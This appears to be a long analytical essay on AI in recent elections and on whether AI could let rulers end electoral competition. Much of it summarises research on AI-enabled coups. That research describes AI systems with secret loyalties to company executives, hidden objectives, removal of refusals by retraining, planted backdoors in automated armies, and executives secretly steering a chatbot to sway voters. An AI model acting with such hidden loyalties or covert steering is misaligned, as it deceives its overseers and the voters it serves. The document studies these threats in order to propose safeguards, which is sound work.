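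Tisza was better at getting attention online too. In the final week, Fidesz politicians posted about two and a half times as much as Tisza's but received around 3.5 million fewer reactions. Fidesz already had plenty of content, so using AI to produce more was unlikely to solve its main problem. Magyar also warned voters about smears before they appeared, which Political Capital thinks made the attacks less effective.

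One election is not enough to rank these causes, but Fidesz's troubles began before it made AI a central part of its campaign. Tisza won 30 percent in the European election of June 2024, three months after it formed, and by Folsz's account it led the polls for roughly a year and a half before the 2026 vote. Fidesz's campaign relied heavily on AI only in the last year. A backlash against AI may have added to the party's troubles. A party already behind in the polls may also be more willing to try shocking videos.

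### What one defeat can show

The effect of AI on the Hungarian vote is the difference between two numbers:

**effect of AI = Fidesz's actual vote − the vote it would have won without AI**

Fidesz's defeat doesn't show whether its AI videos helped or hurt it, because the share of the vote it would have won without them is unknown. It won about 36 percent. If it would have won 33 percent without AI, the videos gained it about 3 points, but if it would have won 39 percent, they lost it about 3.

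Hungary's election shows that an incumbent can use AI heavily, in a system built to favour it, and still lose badly. Fidesz would have had to win about one more voter in ten directly from Tisza to draw level. In the Canadian and Polish experiments, roughly that share of participants changed their stated choice after talking to chatbots, but they had agreed to a political conversation.

The result is weak evidence about other uses of AI. Fidesz mainly used AI to make attack videos, so the election did not test persuasive chatbots, automated harassment or mass challenges to voter registrations. ODIHR found that Hungarians trusted the accuracy of the domestic voter register, and it assessed voting positively in 99 percent of the polling stations it observed.

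Researchers could learn more by comparing districts within Hungary. EDMO reports that obscure Facebook pages aimed AI-generated war videos at voters in the district of the justice minister, Bence Tuzson. If Fidesz lost less support there than in similar districts, the videos might have helped. The comparison would be imperfect because other advertisements for Tuzson and against his Tisza opponent also ran there.

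### The American midterms of 2026

In the United States, too, most of the AI advertising came from the president's side. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, counted 33 AI-made or AI-enhanced ads by late May, 164 by early September and 220 by October. Spending on them rose from at least $19.7 million to more than $137 million, according to the project's reports and Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026). *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) puts the later total at more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure. Republican-affiliated groups produced 90 percent of the ads.

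These totals are probably too low, because campaigns do not always disclose AI and viewers do not always notice it. However, the increase since 2024 may be exaggerated, because some of it may come from a more thorough search. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) describes its search for AI ads as a new line of analysis. The same report puts spending on all advertising in congressional and governors' races at just under $2 billion, so spending on the AI ads known by then was equal to only about 1 percent of that total.

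The Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* (2026) reports that campaigns used AI almost exclusively to attack opponents. James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, was a frequent target. One Republican group spent six figures on an ad campaign that showed him singing in a dress. PolitiFact reported that an ad from the Republican Party's Senate committee showed a fake Talarico reading aloud posts he had actually written. Republicans also used AI against each other, including in an ad that showed a Republican candidate for governor embracing Hillary Clinton.

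*Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that more than 70 percent of AI campaign videos carried no disclosure. The share that deceived people may be smaller, since viewers probably recognised a singing parody as a joke. The fake video of Talarico reading real posts may have been more misleading, because the words themselves were not false.

Talarico won, and Republicans lost the House of Representatives. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, concluded that the ads had not swayed voters. The Republican losses make it unlikely that the ads helped the party much. But the president's party usually loses seats in midterms, and the ads might have won or lost it a few close races. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports that researchers who met at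 Georgetown University just before the vote still considered AI's effectiveness an open question.

Two candidates who tried AI stunts in 2025 also lost. John Reid, a Republican running for lieutenant governor of Virginia, debated an AI version of his opponent after she declined to meet him. Andrew Cuomo, a candidate for mayor of New York, briefly posted a deepfake attacking his main rival, according to Route Fifty's *AI's elections impact likely to grow next year, report warns* (2025).

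Campaigns have also begun trying to influence what chatbots tell voters. In a survey that Xinhua cites, one in five American voters planned to use AI to research a race, and about two in five had already received election information from an AI search summary. Only 1 percent called AI their most credible source. The progressive group Run for Something launched a service that tracks how language models describe candidates and suggests ways to change the answers, and a conservative organisation has published similar research. Influencing chatbot answers may reach more undecided voters than a deepfake, but its effect on the 2026 vote is unknown.

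### Incumbents who won

Narendra Modi remained prime minister after India's 2024 general election, although his party fell from 303 seats to 240 and needed allies to govern. Parties on both sides used AI, often openly. Modi's team had tried live AI translation to reach Tamil speakers. The DMK, which governed Tamil Nadu but was in opposition nationally, made AI videos of its former leader, who died in 2018, praising his son's state government. By one industry estimate, campaigns made more than 50 million calls with cloned voices in the two months before voting began.

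In 2023, Kiran Garimella and Simon Chauchard collected WhatsApp messages from consenting users in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh to measure how much AI-generated content people were sharing. Of 1,858 messages that had gone viral, about two dozen, or roughly 1 percent, contained any. The sample predates the campaign and doesn't cover public platforms, where Altman believes persona bots were active on an unprecedented scale. It is still some of the best evidence available because, unlike a list of famous deepfakes, it was drawn from what people actually received and can therefore show how rare AI content was.

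Controlling the police also gives a government an advantage when fakes spread. During the same campaign, Indian police arrested at least nine people over a doctored video of the home minister, Amit Shah. Six of them worked on social media for the opposition Congress party. The fake gave the police a legitimate reason to investigate, but they could ignore fakes about the opposition.

In Bangladesh, Sheikh Hasina's party won the election of January 2024. A month earlier, the Financial Times had reported that pro-government outlets were promoting fake news clips made with AI tools, one of which cost $24 a month. The main opposition party boycotted the vote after police arrested thousands of its members and supporters, so AI can hardly have decided the result.

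An incumbent can also win with manipulated video made without AI. Before Turkey's 2023 presidential election, Erdoğan showed rallies a clip that used ordinary editing to splice a Kurdish militant commander into his opponent's campaign advertisement. He later came close to admitting that it was a montage. Erdoğan won, but nobody has shown that the clip decided the result.

### A jailed leader's voice in Pakistan

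In Pakistan the opposition used AI to get around state restrictions. Imran Khan, a former prime minister, had been in prison since August 2023. In January 2024 the Supreme Court upheld a decision to take away his party's election symbol, the cricket bat, so its candidates had to run as independents with different symbols. This was a serious handicap because many Pakistani voters cannot read and rely on symbols to find a party on the ballot.

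Khan passed notes to his lawyers, and his party expanded them into a speech in his style. It used ElevenLabs voice-cloning software to produce four minutes of audio, which it played at an online rally in December 2023. Viewers saw a caption identifying the audio as an AI voice based on his notes. Internet monitors recorded social media disruptions in Pakistan during the event. On the night after the February election, the party released a victory speech made the same way.

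Candidates loyal to Khan won 93 seats, more than any party, in an election widely alleged to have been rigged against them. Their rivals formed a coalition and took power. The cloned voice drew a large audience, but nobody measured whether it changed votes. Khan was already very popular, and anger at his imprisonment may have mattered more. AI let his party campaign in his voice while the authorities were preventing him from speaking in public, which extra campaign workers could not have done.

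The same technology also harmed the party. In fake recordings that circulated shortly before the vote, Khan and other politicians from his party appeared to urge supporters to boycott the election. A similar deepfake in Ireland's 2025 presidential election showed Catherine Connolly announcing her withdrawal. Krekó and colleagues report that it caused considerable confusion, though she won. A false boycott call or withdrawal is especially dangerous because it can work by keeping supporters at home on election day, without changing anyone's opinion of a candidate.

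Opponents of other governments have used AI to protect people from arrest. The exiled Belarusian opposition promoted an AI "candidate" during the 2024 parliamentary election and pointed out that the police could not jail him. After Venezuela's disputed election that year, journalists used AI-generated presenters to read the news so that reporters did not have to show their faces. Neither project could change the result, because the governments controlled the vote count.

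### Deception, incumbents and outcomes

| Election | Main users of AI | Main purpose | What researchers or trackers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary, April 2026 | Governing party and its allies | Videos attacking the opposition | Exposure and attitudes, by survey | Government lost |
| US midterms, November 2026 | Groups aligned with the president's party | Attack ads | Number of ads and spending | President's party lost the House |
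| India, 2024 | Government and opposition parties | Calls, translation and campaign videos | AI's share of viral messages in one state | Government won with fewer seats |
| Bangladesh, January 2024 | Pro-government outlets | Fake news clips | No systematic measure | Government won after a boycott |
| Pakistan, February 2024 | Party of a jailed opposition leader | Speeches in his cloned voice | Online views | Most seats, but rivals formed the government |

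Much of the AI content in elections is not meant to deceive. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 examples from the 2024 elections collected by *Wired* and found no deceptive intent in half of them. They also argued that most of the deceptive examples would have been cheap to make without AI. Journalists are more likely to report a shocking fake than a routine translation, so the share of deceptive uses in everyday campaigning may be even lower.

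It is harder to estimate how often incumbents are responsible. They or their allies were the main source in Hungary, Bangladesh and the American midterms, but these are prominent cases and may not be typical. The International Panel on the Information Environment, a scientific group, counted 215 uses of generative AI in elections in 2024, many of them from unidentified sources. Governments can benefit from this anonymity, as they do with online abuse.

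Comparing winners with losers does not measure AI's effect either. Fidesz and Cuomo were both behind in the polls when they posted deepfakes of their rivals. If trailing candidates take more risks with AI, candidates who use it will often lose even if it helps them a little.

The best-known claim that AI changed a national result comes from Slovakia. Two days before the parliamentary election of September 2023, a fake recording appeared in which the liberal leader Michal Šimečka seemed to discuss buying votes. His party lost by about five points to Smer, which was in opposition at the time. Krekó and colleagues say audio deepfakes might have shifted voters towards Smer. Lluis de Nadal and Peter Jančárik reviewed the case in 2024 and found no good evidence that the recording had decided the election. They pointed instead to Slovaks' low trust in institutions and years of false claims by their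 own politicians.

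## Could AI turn unfair competition into no competition?

AI could end electoral competition, but probably not just by making existing tactics easier to carry out. Many rulers cannot count on enough soldiers, officials and party members to help them end competition, so they put up with elections they might lose. AI already lets a small staff watch and harass more people. To remove any chance of an opposition victory, most rulers would also need AI that could replace the people who might refuse to help, and they would need to control that AI themselves.

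### Why rulers hold elections they might lose

An opposition that is about to win leaves a competitive authoritarian ruler with two bad options. As *Competitive Authoritarianism* explains, he can steal the election or close parliament, which may isolate the country and start a revolt, or he can let the vote go ahead and risk losing power. The political scientist Robert Dahl described this kind of choice as a comparison of two costs. A ruler will allow competition as long as

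**cost of suppressing the opposition > cost of tolerating it**

Tolerating competition can be very dangerous for a ruler. Fatos Nano of Albania, Alberto Fujimori of Peru and Slobodan Milošević of Serbia all went to prison after leaving office. Where competition survives anyway, suppressing it must look even more dangerous to the ruler, or the ruler must be unable to do it.

In the 1990s, much of the pressure on governments not to suppress opposition came from abroad. *Competitive Authoritarianism* distinguishes linkage (the density of a country's ties to the United States and the European Union) from leverage (its vulnerability to Western pressure). Where linkage was high, abuses quickly became news abroad, Western governments were more likely to respond, and more people at home had something to lose if their country became isolated. According to the book, this is why regimes with dense Western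 ties became democracies.

This pressure had weakened by 2019. In Honduras, a packed Supreme Court set aside a constitutional ban on re-election, President Juan Orlando Hernández won a vote marred by irregularities, and the Trump administration stayed silent. Yet Levitsky and Way found that of the 35 regimes they had followed since the early 1990s, only Belarus, Cambodia, Cameroon, Nicaragua and Russia were fully authoritarian in 2019. Fifteen were democracies and fifteen were still competitive authoritarian. If fear of the West had been the main restraint on rulers, many more should have ended competition by then.

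Part of their explanation is that no alternative to elections has wide support. In the 1960s and 1970s, prestigious leaders such as Tanzania's Julius Nyerere could present single-party rule as a better system. Now people in most countries see multiparty elections as the proper way to gain office and value being able to vote out a bad government, even if they care less about other liberal principles.

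### Organizational power and pluralism by default

The rest of the explanation concerns what rulers are able to do. Their organizational power depends on the scope and cohesion of the ruling party and the coercive agencies. Scope means how far these organizations reach. *Measuring Organizational Power* (Levitsky and Way, 2012) scores a state's coercive scope as high when it has large, well-equipped security forces across the country and agencies that can monitor and repress opponents in individual villages or neighbourhoods. Cohesion means that members stay loyal and obey in a crisis, even when ordered to shoot at a crowd or falsify an election result.

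In *The Dynamics of Autocratic Coercive Capacity after the Cold War*, Levitsky and Way (2006) distinguish the scope of a government's coercive forces from their cohesion. A government needs scope for surveillance, infiltration and routine police harassment, and cohesion to use open violence against large protests. Armenia's government had both and survived large protests, while Georgia's had neither and fell to much weaker ones.

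Ruling parties differ in cohesion too. Those held together only by jobs and money tend to split when the money runs out or the leader has to name a successor, as happened in Kenya, Malawi, Senegal and Zambia. Parties formed in a violent struggle, such as Frelimo in Mozambique and ZANU-PF in Zimbabwe, survived severe economic crises intact. Splits weaken the ruling party and strengthen the opposition, because defectors take their skills and money with them. Much of the money and organisation behind successful opposition challenges in Zambia, Kenya, Georgia and Ukraine came from former officials who had changed sides only weeks or months earlier.

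Way argues in *Pluralism by Default* that political competition often exists because a would-be autocrat lacks the means to steal elections, censor the press or repress opponents. In Kyrgyzstan in 2010, a few thousand lightly armed protesters overwhelmed the police and took over government buildings. In Madagascar in 2002, the army refused to repress people protesting against a stolen election, and the president fell. Neither country needed a strong democratic movement to have real competition. State weakness also makes it hard to build a stable democracy afterwards, because the new government inherits the same poorly organised state.

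If competition survives mostly because rulers lack capable and obedient organisations, AI could end that competition by giving rulers such organisations. This could happen even if no one's beliefs about democracy changed.

### AI workers who obey one leader

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, make the fullest case that AI could supply such organisations. They observe that even dictators need other people to fight, govern and produce goods, which gives those people some power over them. Their argument concerns AI that outperforms top human experts in fields such as strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design. In April 2025 they judged that existing systems were far from this level but that such AI could plausibly arrive within five to ten years.

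A leader could openly make AI workers loyal to himself. Human loyalty has to be earned and can be lost, but developers could train an AI system to put one person's instructions first. Heads of state might present this as ordinary administration, since officials are supposed to carry out their lawful policies and they often command the armed forces. In one of the report's scenarios, a popular president replaces civil servants with AI systems with only minimal legal checks, and the work continues even though some officials resign in protest.

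AI systems could also have secret loyalties, appearing to serve a ministry or army while working for someone else, most likely an executive at the company that built them. That executive could tell one generation of AI to build the same loyalty into the next. Researchers have trained models that hide a goal until a condition is met, but Davidson and colleagues considered AI deception in early 2025 basic and easy to discover. In an auditing experiment they cite, teams with access to a model's training data found its hidden objective, while those who could only question the model did not.

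The remaining danger is that a few people have exclusive access to the most capable systems. Davidson and colleagues expect the largest AI company to have about 10²³ operations per second of computing power by 2030. Estimates for a human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. If AI needs as much computation as a brain to do the same work, the company could run between 1 million and 10 billion AI workers. That assumption could be wrong, but even 1 million workers is more than most governments have in their civil services.

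For an incumbent, these dangers can work against each other. A president who replaces his generals with AI no longer has to worry that they will defect, but the company that built the AI may have given it a secret loyalty.

### From backsliding to a coup

Most of the report is about military AI, but it also describes how an elected leader could go from democratic backsliding to a coup without military AI. Governments rarely use all their legal powers because they do not have enough staff. With cheap AI labour, a leader could enforce the law against far more opponents and expand surveillance. He could then replace officials who might refuse or leak his orders, including at bodies meant to check him, such as electoral commissions. If he alone had the best AI advice, he could use it to find legal loopholes, form alliances and remove checks in ways that are easy to deny.

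In the report's example, the leader wins landslides with targeted messages and prosecutes his opponents. He then stages a cyberattack, blames a foreign power and declares an emergency. Nobody can stop him by the time he dissolves the legislature.

Davidson and colleagues add that AI could make countries easier to capture even if no leader is planning to capture them. Mass job losses could cause unrest, which has historically raised the risk of coups. A government that taxed a few AI companies instead of millions of workers would also depend less on its citizens, much as oil income can make rulers less accountable.

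The landslides are the least convincing step in the example. In the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, hidden persuasion by a chatbot barely moved opinion, and Fidesz lost badly despite its heavy use of AI. This evidence does not refute the scenario, which assumes much more persuasive systems that the opposition lacks. But the steps involving enforcement and obedient officials need fewer assumptions, and a ruler who can disqualify his main rival and control the count does not need to be popular.

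### Who would have to be replaced

A ruler who wanted to end political competition would need help with several kinds of work, and people can obstruct him at each stage.

| Work | What people can do while he needs them | What AI would have to do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and watching opponents | Leave out names or leak the list | Match faces and read posts, which it already does |
| Producing propaganda | Resign, or tell the audience the truth | Write and present the material, which it can largely do |
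| Prosecuting opponents | Refuse to bring a weak case | Build the case, and have legal authority to bring it |
| Running the election | Refuse to change or certify the result | Control the count, and have legal authority to declare the winner |
| Organising the party | Defect and help the opposition | Replace campaign staff, and local leaders whom voters know |
| Policing and fighting | Stand aside or change sides | Control crowds and hold buildings without human crews |

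Propagandists are among the easiest people to replace with AI, but their refusal to cooperate has sometimes mattered. During Ukraine's disputed election in 2004, a sign-language interpreter on state television ignored the announcer's script and told deaf viewers that the official result was false. Many journalists at state and private stations then rebelled against government control. An AI interpreter would have followed the script, although opponents could still have reached people through other channels.

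Prosecutors can also refuse, but a determined government may find someone else. In September 2025 Erik Siebert, a federal prosecutor in Virginia, left his post under pressure after his office doubted the evidence for the mortgage fraud case against Letitia James, the New York attorney general. His replacement, Lindsey Halligan, obtained an indictment within weeks. A judge dismissed it because Halligan's appointment was unlawful, and two grand juries then declined to issue a new indictment. AI could have prepared the case without objecting, but it could not have replaced the judge or the jurors unless the law changed.

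Election officials have a similar power to refuse. In January 2021 Trump asked Brad Raffensperger, who ran elections in the US state of Georgia, to "find" enough votes to reverse his defeat there. Raffensperger refused, and a recording of the call became public. Software that obeyed the president would not have refused or released a recording, but to change the result it would also have needed control of paper ballots and of counts that local officials had already reported.

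Soldiers are often the last obstacle to a leader who tries to end political competition. When South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law in December 2024, he sent troops to the National Assembly. Many of them moved slowly and avoided using force, and a commander later testified that he had not carried out an order to drag lawmakers out. Enough lawmakers got in to vote the declaration down within hours, but they might have been kept out if Yoon had sent robots that obeyed him.

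A ruler would not have to automate a whole army. Davidson and colleagues point out that 60 troops overthrew the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967. But such small groups succeed only if the rest of the army does not intervene, so a ruler with a few automated units would still depend on what human soldiers decided to do.

### Scope is easier to automate than cohesion

AI can already extend the scope of state coercion, as it did when Georgia fined protesters, but it does not ensure that a police officer will obey an order to shoot.

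Suppose a ruler needs ten commanders to carry out an illegal order. If each has a 90 percent chance of obeying and they decide independently, then

**chance that all obey = 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%**

Doubling the number of activists the police can follow does not change this figure. Replacing five of the commanders with AI that always obeys raises it to 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent, and replacing nine raises it to 90 percent. The ruler gains most of his security only after replacing nearly everyone whose refusal could stop him.

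Real commanders base their decisions partly on what the others do, so one refusal can lead to many. A ruler may also be able to manage without some of them. The decisions of AI systems may be even more closely linked. If every unit runs a copy of the same model, they might all obey or all refuse, whereas a human army can split.

AI might also increase cohesion without replacing anyone. A ruler could use it to search officers' messages for signs of a plot, so officers would take a greater risk by discussing whether to refuse an order. The calibration dilemma applies here too, because plotters are rare and a system that often accused loyal officers could turn them against the ruler. This may still be the way AI could increase cohesion soonest, since it needs no robots and no change in who holds legal authority.

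### Weak states may not be able to use it

Pluralism by default is most common in countries with weak states, many of them in Africa, and these countries are also the least prepared to use advanced AI. A face-matching system needs photographs linked to names, but the World Bank estimated in 2022 that about 850 million people had no official identification, most of them in sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia. Governments also need reliable electricity, technicians and police who act on what the system finds. Kyrgyzstan's government fell because it could not defend its buildings, so a better list of protesters would not have helped it much.

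A weak state can still buy a finished service from abroad, as Georgia did with its face-matching system. Mobile phone companies hold useful data even where civil registries are poor, and a language model can do work that a ministry has no staff trained to do.

Buying software is still much easier than replacing an army. AI may therefore help weak governments harass known opponents well before it helps them survive an uprising. Political competition is probably in greater danger of ending completely in countries such as Turkey, where the state has good records, money and capable security forces, but courts, parties and voters can still obstruct the ruler.

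### Dependence on suppliers

Few governments build leading AI models themselves. A ruler who replaced his officials with AI would therefore rely more on a company, often a foreign one, that could raise its prices, restrict how he used its models or cut off the service. Companies have already tried to set such limits.

In August 2025, *The Guardian* and its partners reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, had stored recordings of huge numbers of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft investigated and in September cut off some of the cloud and AI services the unit used, because Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. By then, *The Guardian* reported, the unit had moved the data and planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud. Microsoft could not stop the surveillance if another supplier was willing to help.

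Semafor reported the same month that Anthropic had angered White House officials by refusing to let contractors for federal law enforcement agencies use its model Claude for some surveillance work. A larger dispute followed in early 2026, when the Pentagon demanded that AI companies allow any lawful use of their models. Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said he would designate the company a risk to the military supply chain.

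OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day. It accepted the "all lawful purposes" standard but said the agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures against Anthropic, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

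Davidson and colleagues had argued that contracts make good safeguards because a government cannot change a supplier's terms on its own. The Pentagon dispute partly supports this argument, since the government could not make Anthropic drop its exceptions and the company could challenge its punishment in court. But the government could threaten the company's other business and turn to a competitor. Limits set by suppliers are therefore stronger when several leading companies share them or a legislature makes them law.

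A ruler may also be able to avoid suppliers by running a freely available model on his own computers. Such models are usually somewhat less capable than the best commercial ones, but they may be good enough to sort posts or draft tax cases. Suppliers' limits on use matter more if he needs the most advanced systems, as he would in most of the scenarios that Davidson and colleagues describe.

### Would the AI obey an unlawful order?

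Developers could train AI systems to refuse illegal orders. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose designing AI agents to obey a broad set of laws even when their users tell them to break those laws. They warn that "AI henchmen", agents that serve their users loyally but ignore the law, would be especially dangerous in government. Punishing users afterwards is a poor substitute, because officials often have legal immunity and a successful coup leader can control the courts.

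AI could refuse more dependably than people. A soldier who wants to refuse may fear prison or worry about his family, while a well-trained model would not need courage to refuse. A ruler can dismiss officials until he finds one who will do the job, but he could not get around a model this way if every copy refused.

But the proposal works best against orders that are clearly illegal, and much strategic election manipulation is legal. A law-following agent might refuse to falsify a count but agree to audit an opposition donor whose tax return contains a real mistake. Choosing people for audits because of their politics is illegal in many countries, but an agent that sees only one donor's file may be unable to tell why that donor was chosen. Davidson and colleagues accept that some misuse becomes visible only across many conversations, so they recommend keeping logs and reviewing them for patterns.

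An incumbent can also change the law or choose who interprets it. After Honduras's Supreme Court ruled that the ban on re-election did not apply, an AI agent that accepted court rulings would have treated Hernández's candidacy as lawful. An agent that rejected the ruling would have put its own reading of the constitution above the court's. Many people would find that alarming in a system that controlled weapons, even if its reading was right.

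A ruler could also try to deceive the system. Davidson and colleagues note that AI may have less information than a human official about recent events and be easier to fool with false information. A leader with a strong AI adviser could use it to find legal arguments that the military's AI would accept, including loopholes that human officers would not take seriously. He could also retrain a model to remove its refusals if he had access to its weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour.

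One safeguard is to make AI systems stop and ask several people, including a judge, for approval when the law is in doubt. This would make the systems harder for one person to misuse, but it would also slow legitimate action in an emergency. It depends on at least one of those people being independent of the ruler, and a government that has packed the courts may already have made that difficult.

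### Legitimacy without uncertainty

AI does not make a ruler legitimate in other people's eyes. If citizens, business leaders and foreign governments believe that only an election can confer power, a ruler who abolishes elections will face resistance even if his AI systems obey him. As long as the economy depends on human workers, they can go on strike. An unpopular government may also find it harder to borrow, trade or keep skilled people in the country.

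This protects the holding of elections better than it protects competition. Cambodia's government had the main opposition party dissolved in 2017, and the ruling party won all 125 seats in the next year's election. A hegemonic ruler can keep holding elections while removing any uncertainty about who will win. AI could help him do this less visibly, for example by finding a separate legal defect in each serious opposition candidate's papers.

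Davidson and colleagues would also expect public resistance to matter less as AI improves. If machines could do most work, a ruler could replace strikers, and if machines could fight, he would have less to fear from a crowd. The public would lose much of its practical power without the government becoming any more legitimate. Replacing people on this scale would require AI and robots throughout the economy, including in power stations, ports and hospitals, so it is much further off than automated censorship or surveillance.

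### The proposed safeguards

Davidson and colleagues recommend setting rules for AI, building technical protections to enforce them and sharing control among several institutions. For an incumbent who is already tilting elections, the most relevant proposals are these:

- Government AI should serve legitimate state functions and not a party's interests.
- No single person should control enough military AI to carry out a coup.
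- Armies should buy AI from several independent developers, so that one company's secret loyalties or security flaws do not affect every system.
- Independent auditors should inspect training data and the inside of models for hidden loyalties.
- Legislators from all major parties should know what the most capable systems can do and how the government uses them.
- Developers should share strategic AI widely, including with opposition parties, so that the ruler is not the only one with expert advice.

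Some of these measures conflict with other kinds of safety. Wider access to hacking or weapons tools could help terrorists or foreign enemies, so Davidson and colleagues would limit those tools to a few groups that watch one another. They also oppose merging the leading companies into one national project unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. A single project might be easier to protect from foreign spies, but it would put the best AI under one authority and leave no equally capable outsider to check it.

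A leader who wants more power could try to remove any of these protections. Davidson and colleagues reply that some leaders will seize power only if they get an easy opportunity, so protections may prevent many attempts even if a determined person could defeat them. This is plausible, but it is less reassuring about a ruler who has spent years removing other checks.

They also say their analysis of safeguards applies specifically to democracies. In a competitive authoritarian regime, the auditor, the judge and the legislative committee may already answer to the incumbent. Parliament can also abolish a watchdog, as Georgia's did with its data protection authority. The safeguards most likely to survive under such a regime are those the government does not control, such as refusals a foreign developer trained into its models, or capable AI the opposition can run on its own computers.

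## Can an unfair election still be told apart from a seizure of power?

An unfair election can usually be told apart from a seizure of power, because most seizures involve a specific act on a known date, such as annulling a lost election, whereas an incumbent who only tilts the contest can still lose and leave. But nobody knows for certain whether an incumbent will leave until he loses, and the control that helps him tilt an election can later help him cancel one. AI also makes it possible for a private company to secretly decide the result, a case the older categories do not cover.

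### Why coups have dates

A seizure of power breaks the rules that decide who holds power, while strategic manipulation keeps those rules but makes the contest unfair. Political scientists who count coups rely on this difference. Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne, whose data Bermeo uses, define a coup as an illegal and overt attempt by soldiers or other state elites to unseat the sitting executive. They count it as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), which examines how AI could undermine civilian control, adopts this definition as a clear end point. It argues that AI systems can contribute to a coup, but coordination among them does not make an event a coup.

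The definition leaves out a president who loses an election and refuses to leave office, because he is the sitting executive. He still seizes power in the broader sense, since he keeps it by breaking the rules.

Military coups are easy to date because they usually have to be public to work. Davidson explains why in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview from August 2025, drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers do not want to fight one another, so they try to join whichever side they expect to win. Plotters therefore capture a radio station, announce that the generals support them and hope that nobody contradicts them. A tenth of the army may be enough to carry out a coup if the other soldiers do not know what their colleagues think.

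An elected leader who is removing checks on his power has the opposite interest, because he meets less resistance if few people notice. AI could blur this contrast. Robots that already obey the plotters do not need convincing, so plotters who relied on them might announce nothing until the coup was over.

### Three kinds of AI-enabled power grab

In an interview with Wiblin, *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group*, Davidson distinguished three ways a small group could use AI to take control of a country.

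| Route | How AI could help | Does the group's leader hold public office? | Is there a clear date? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military coup | Plotters take control of AI systems in the existing armed forces | Often | Yes |
| Self-built hard power | A private group builds its own AI-controlled force | Not necessarily | Yes, when it uses the force, though it may build it in secret |
| Autocratisation | An elected leader uses AI to dismantle checks and balances | Yes | Often not |

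*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists several ways to take over an automated army, including political subversion, cyber-attacks, hidden backdoors and instructions that insiders have planted.

Davidson also calls autocratisation an "executive coup", but accepts that the idea is "fuzzy". People tend not to say that one has happened until near the end of the process, as in Venezuela. Bermeo uses "executive coup" only for a sudden suspension of the constitution. She calls the gradual process executive aggrandizement and contrasts it with every kind of coup. A warning about "AI-enabled coups" may therefore include events that Bermeo would not call coups.

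Rose Hadshar, who wrote *AI-Enabled Coups* with Davidson and Lukas Finnveden, thinks gradual change could be just as dangerous as a deliberate power grab. In a December 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, she said several processes could reinforce one another. If AI did most paid work, citizens would lose the influence that comes from their labour and taxes. They might also fail to notice who was gaining power, because events moved too fast or powerful people hid what was happening.

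In one scenario she described to 80,000 Hours, a small group of oligarchs decides US foreign policy and investment without anyone having to cancel an election or falsify a count. Party insiders choose the candidates with biased AI systems run by big technology companies, and every candidate who gets through approves of what those companies are doing. Voters then pick whoever offers the best state handouts.

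The scenario depends on AI that can replace most human workers. Hadshar said that if AI never advanced beyond its level at the time, she would worry about moderate concentration of power but not much about the extreme kind.

### Five tests

Unfair elections and seizures of power can differ in five ways, and each difference suggests a test.

- **Could the opposition still win?** The contest is real if serious challengers can run, campaign and have their votes counted, even if they do so at a disadvantage.
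- **Would the incumbent leave after losing?** A close election means little if the loser stays in office.
- **Could a later election reverse the result?** Voters need another chance, under rules that still let them use it.
- **Does the actor hold public office?** Levitsky and Way's category is about incumbents who abuse the state, and a private company has no office that voters can take away.
- **Did someone break a rule at an identifiable time?** The rule has to concern who holds power. A minister who breaks procurement law commits an offence but does not seize the government.

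Whether an incumbent leaves office depends on other people as well as on him. In late 2018, after a Russian naval attack, Ukraine's president Petro Poroshenko declared martial law, which would have postponed the coming election. He amended the declaration partly because his allies objected, and he lost the election badly to Volodymyr Zelensky. Levitsky and Way use the episode to show how a weak ruling party can stop a president from consolidating power.

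### Four invented cases

Suppose a president faces one serious challenger.

- **The better campaign.** Both sides use AI, but the president's party has paid for a more persuasive chatbot. He wins with 54 percent of the vote.
- **The closed market.** The president's regulators threaten AI companies and broadcasters until they stop serving the challenger. He wins with 52 percent, and officials count the votes honestly.
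- **The annulled vote.** The president gets 47 percent and loses. AI agents that run the state's investigative agencies, and obey him, produce 40,000 reports of irregularities overnight. The electoral commission cites them to annul the result, and he stays in office.
- **The steered chatbot.** The executives of an AI company secretly instruct its chatbot, which 40 percent of voters use, to favour the challenger. She wins narrowly without knowing about it.

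| Test | Better campaign | Closed market | Annulled vote | Steered chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could the opposition still win? | Yes | Yes, with difficulty | It won the vote but not the office | It did win |
| Would the incumbent leave after losing? | Nothing suggests otherwise | Unknown | No | He did leave |
| Could a later election reverse the result? | Yes | Probably, if the pressure does not increase | Only if he holds one and accepts the result | It could remove the new president but not the executives |
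| Does the actor hold public office? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Did someone break a rule about who holds power at an identifiable time? | No | Probably not | Yes, unless the law allows such an annulment | Perhaps not, and the date is secret |
| Closest category | Ordinary victory | Competitive authoritarianism | Seizure of power | None of the older ones |

### Where the tests disagree

The closed market is hard to classify because it may have the same effect as fraud. Suppose the pressure on companies gained the president 3 points, and without it he would have received 49 percent and lost. If officials had added the same 3 points during the count, most people would say he had stolen the election.

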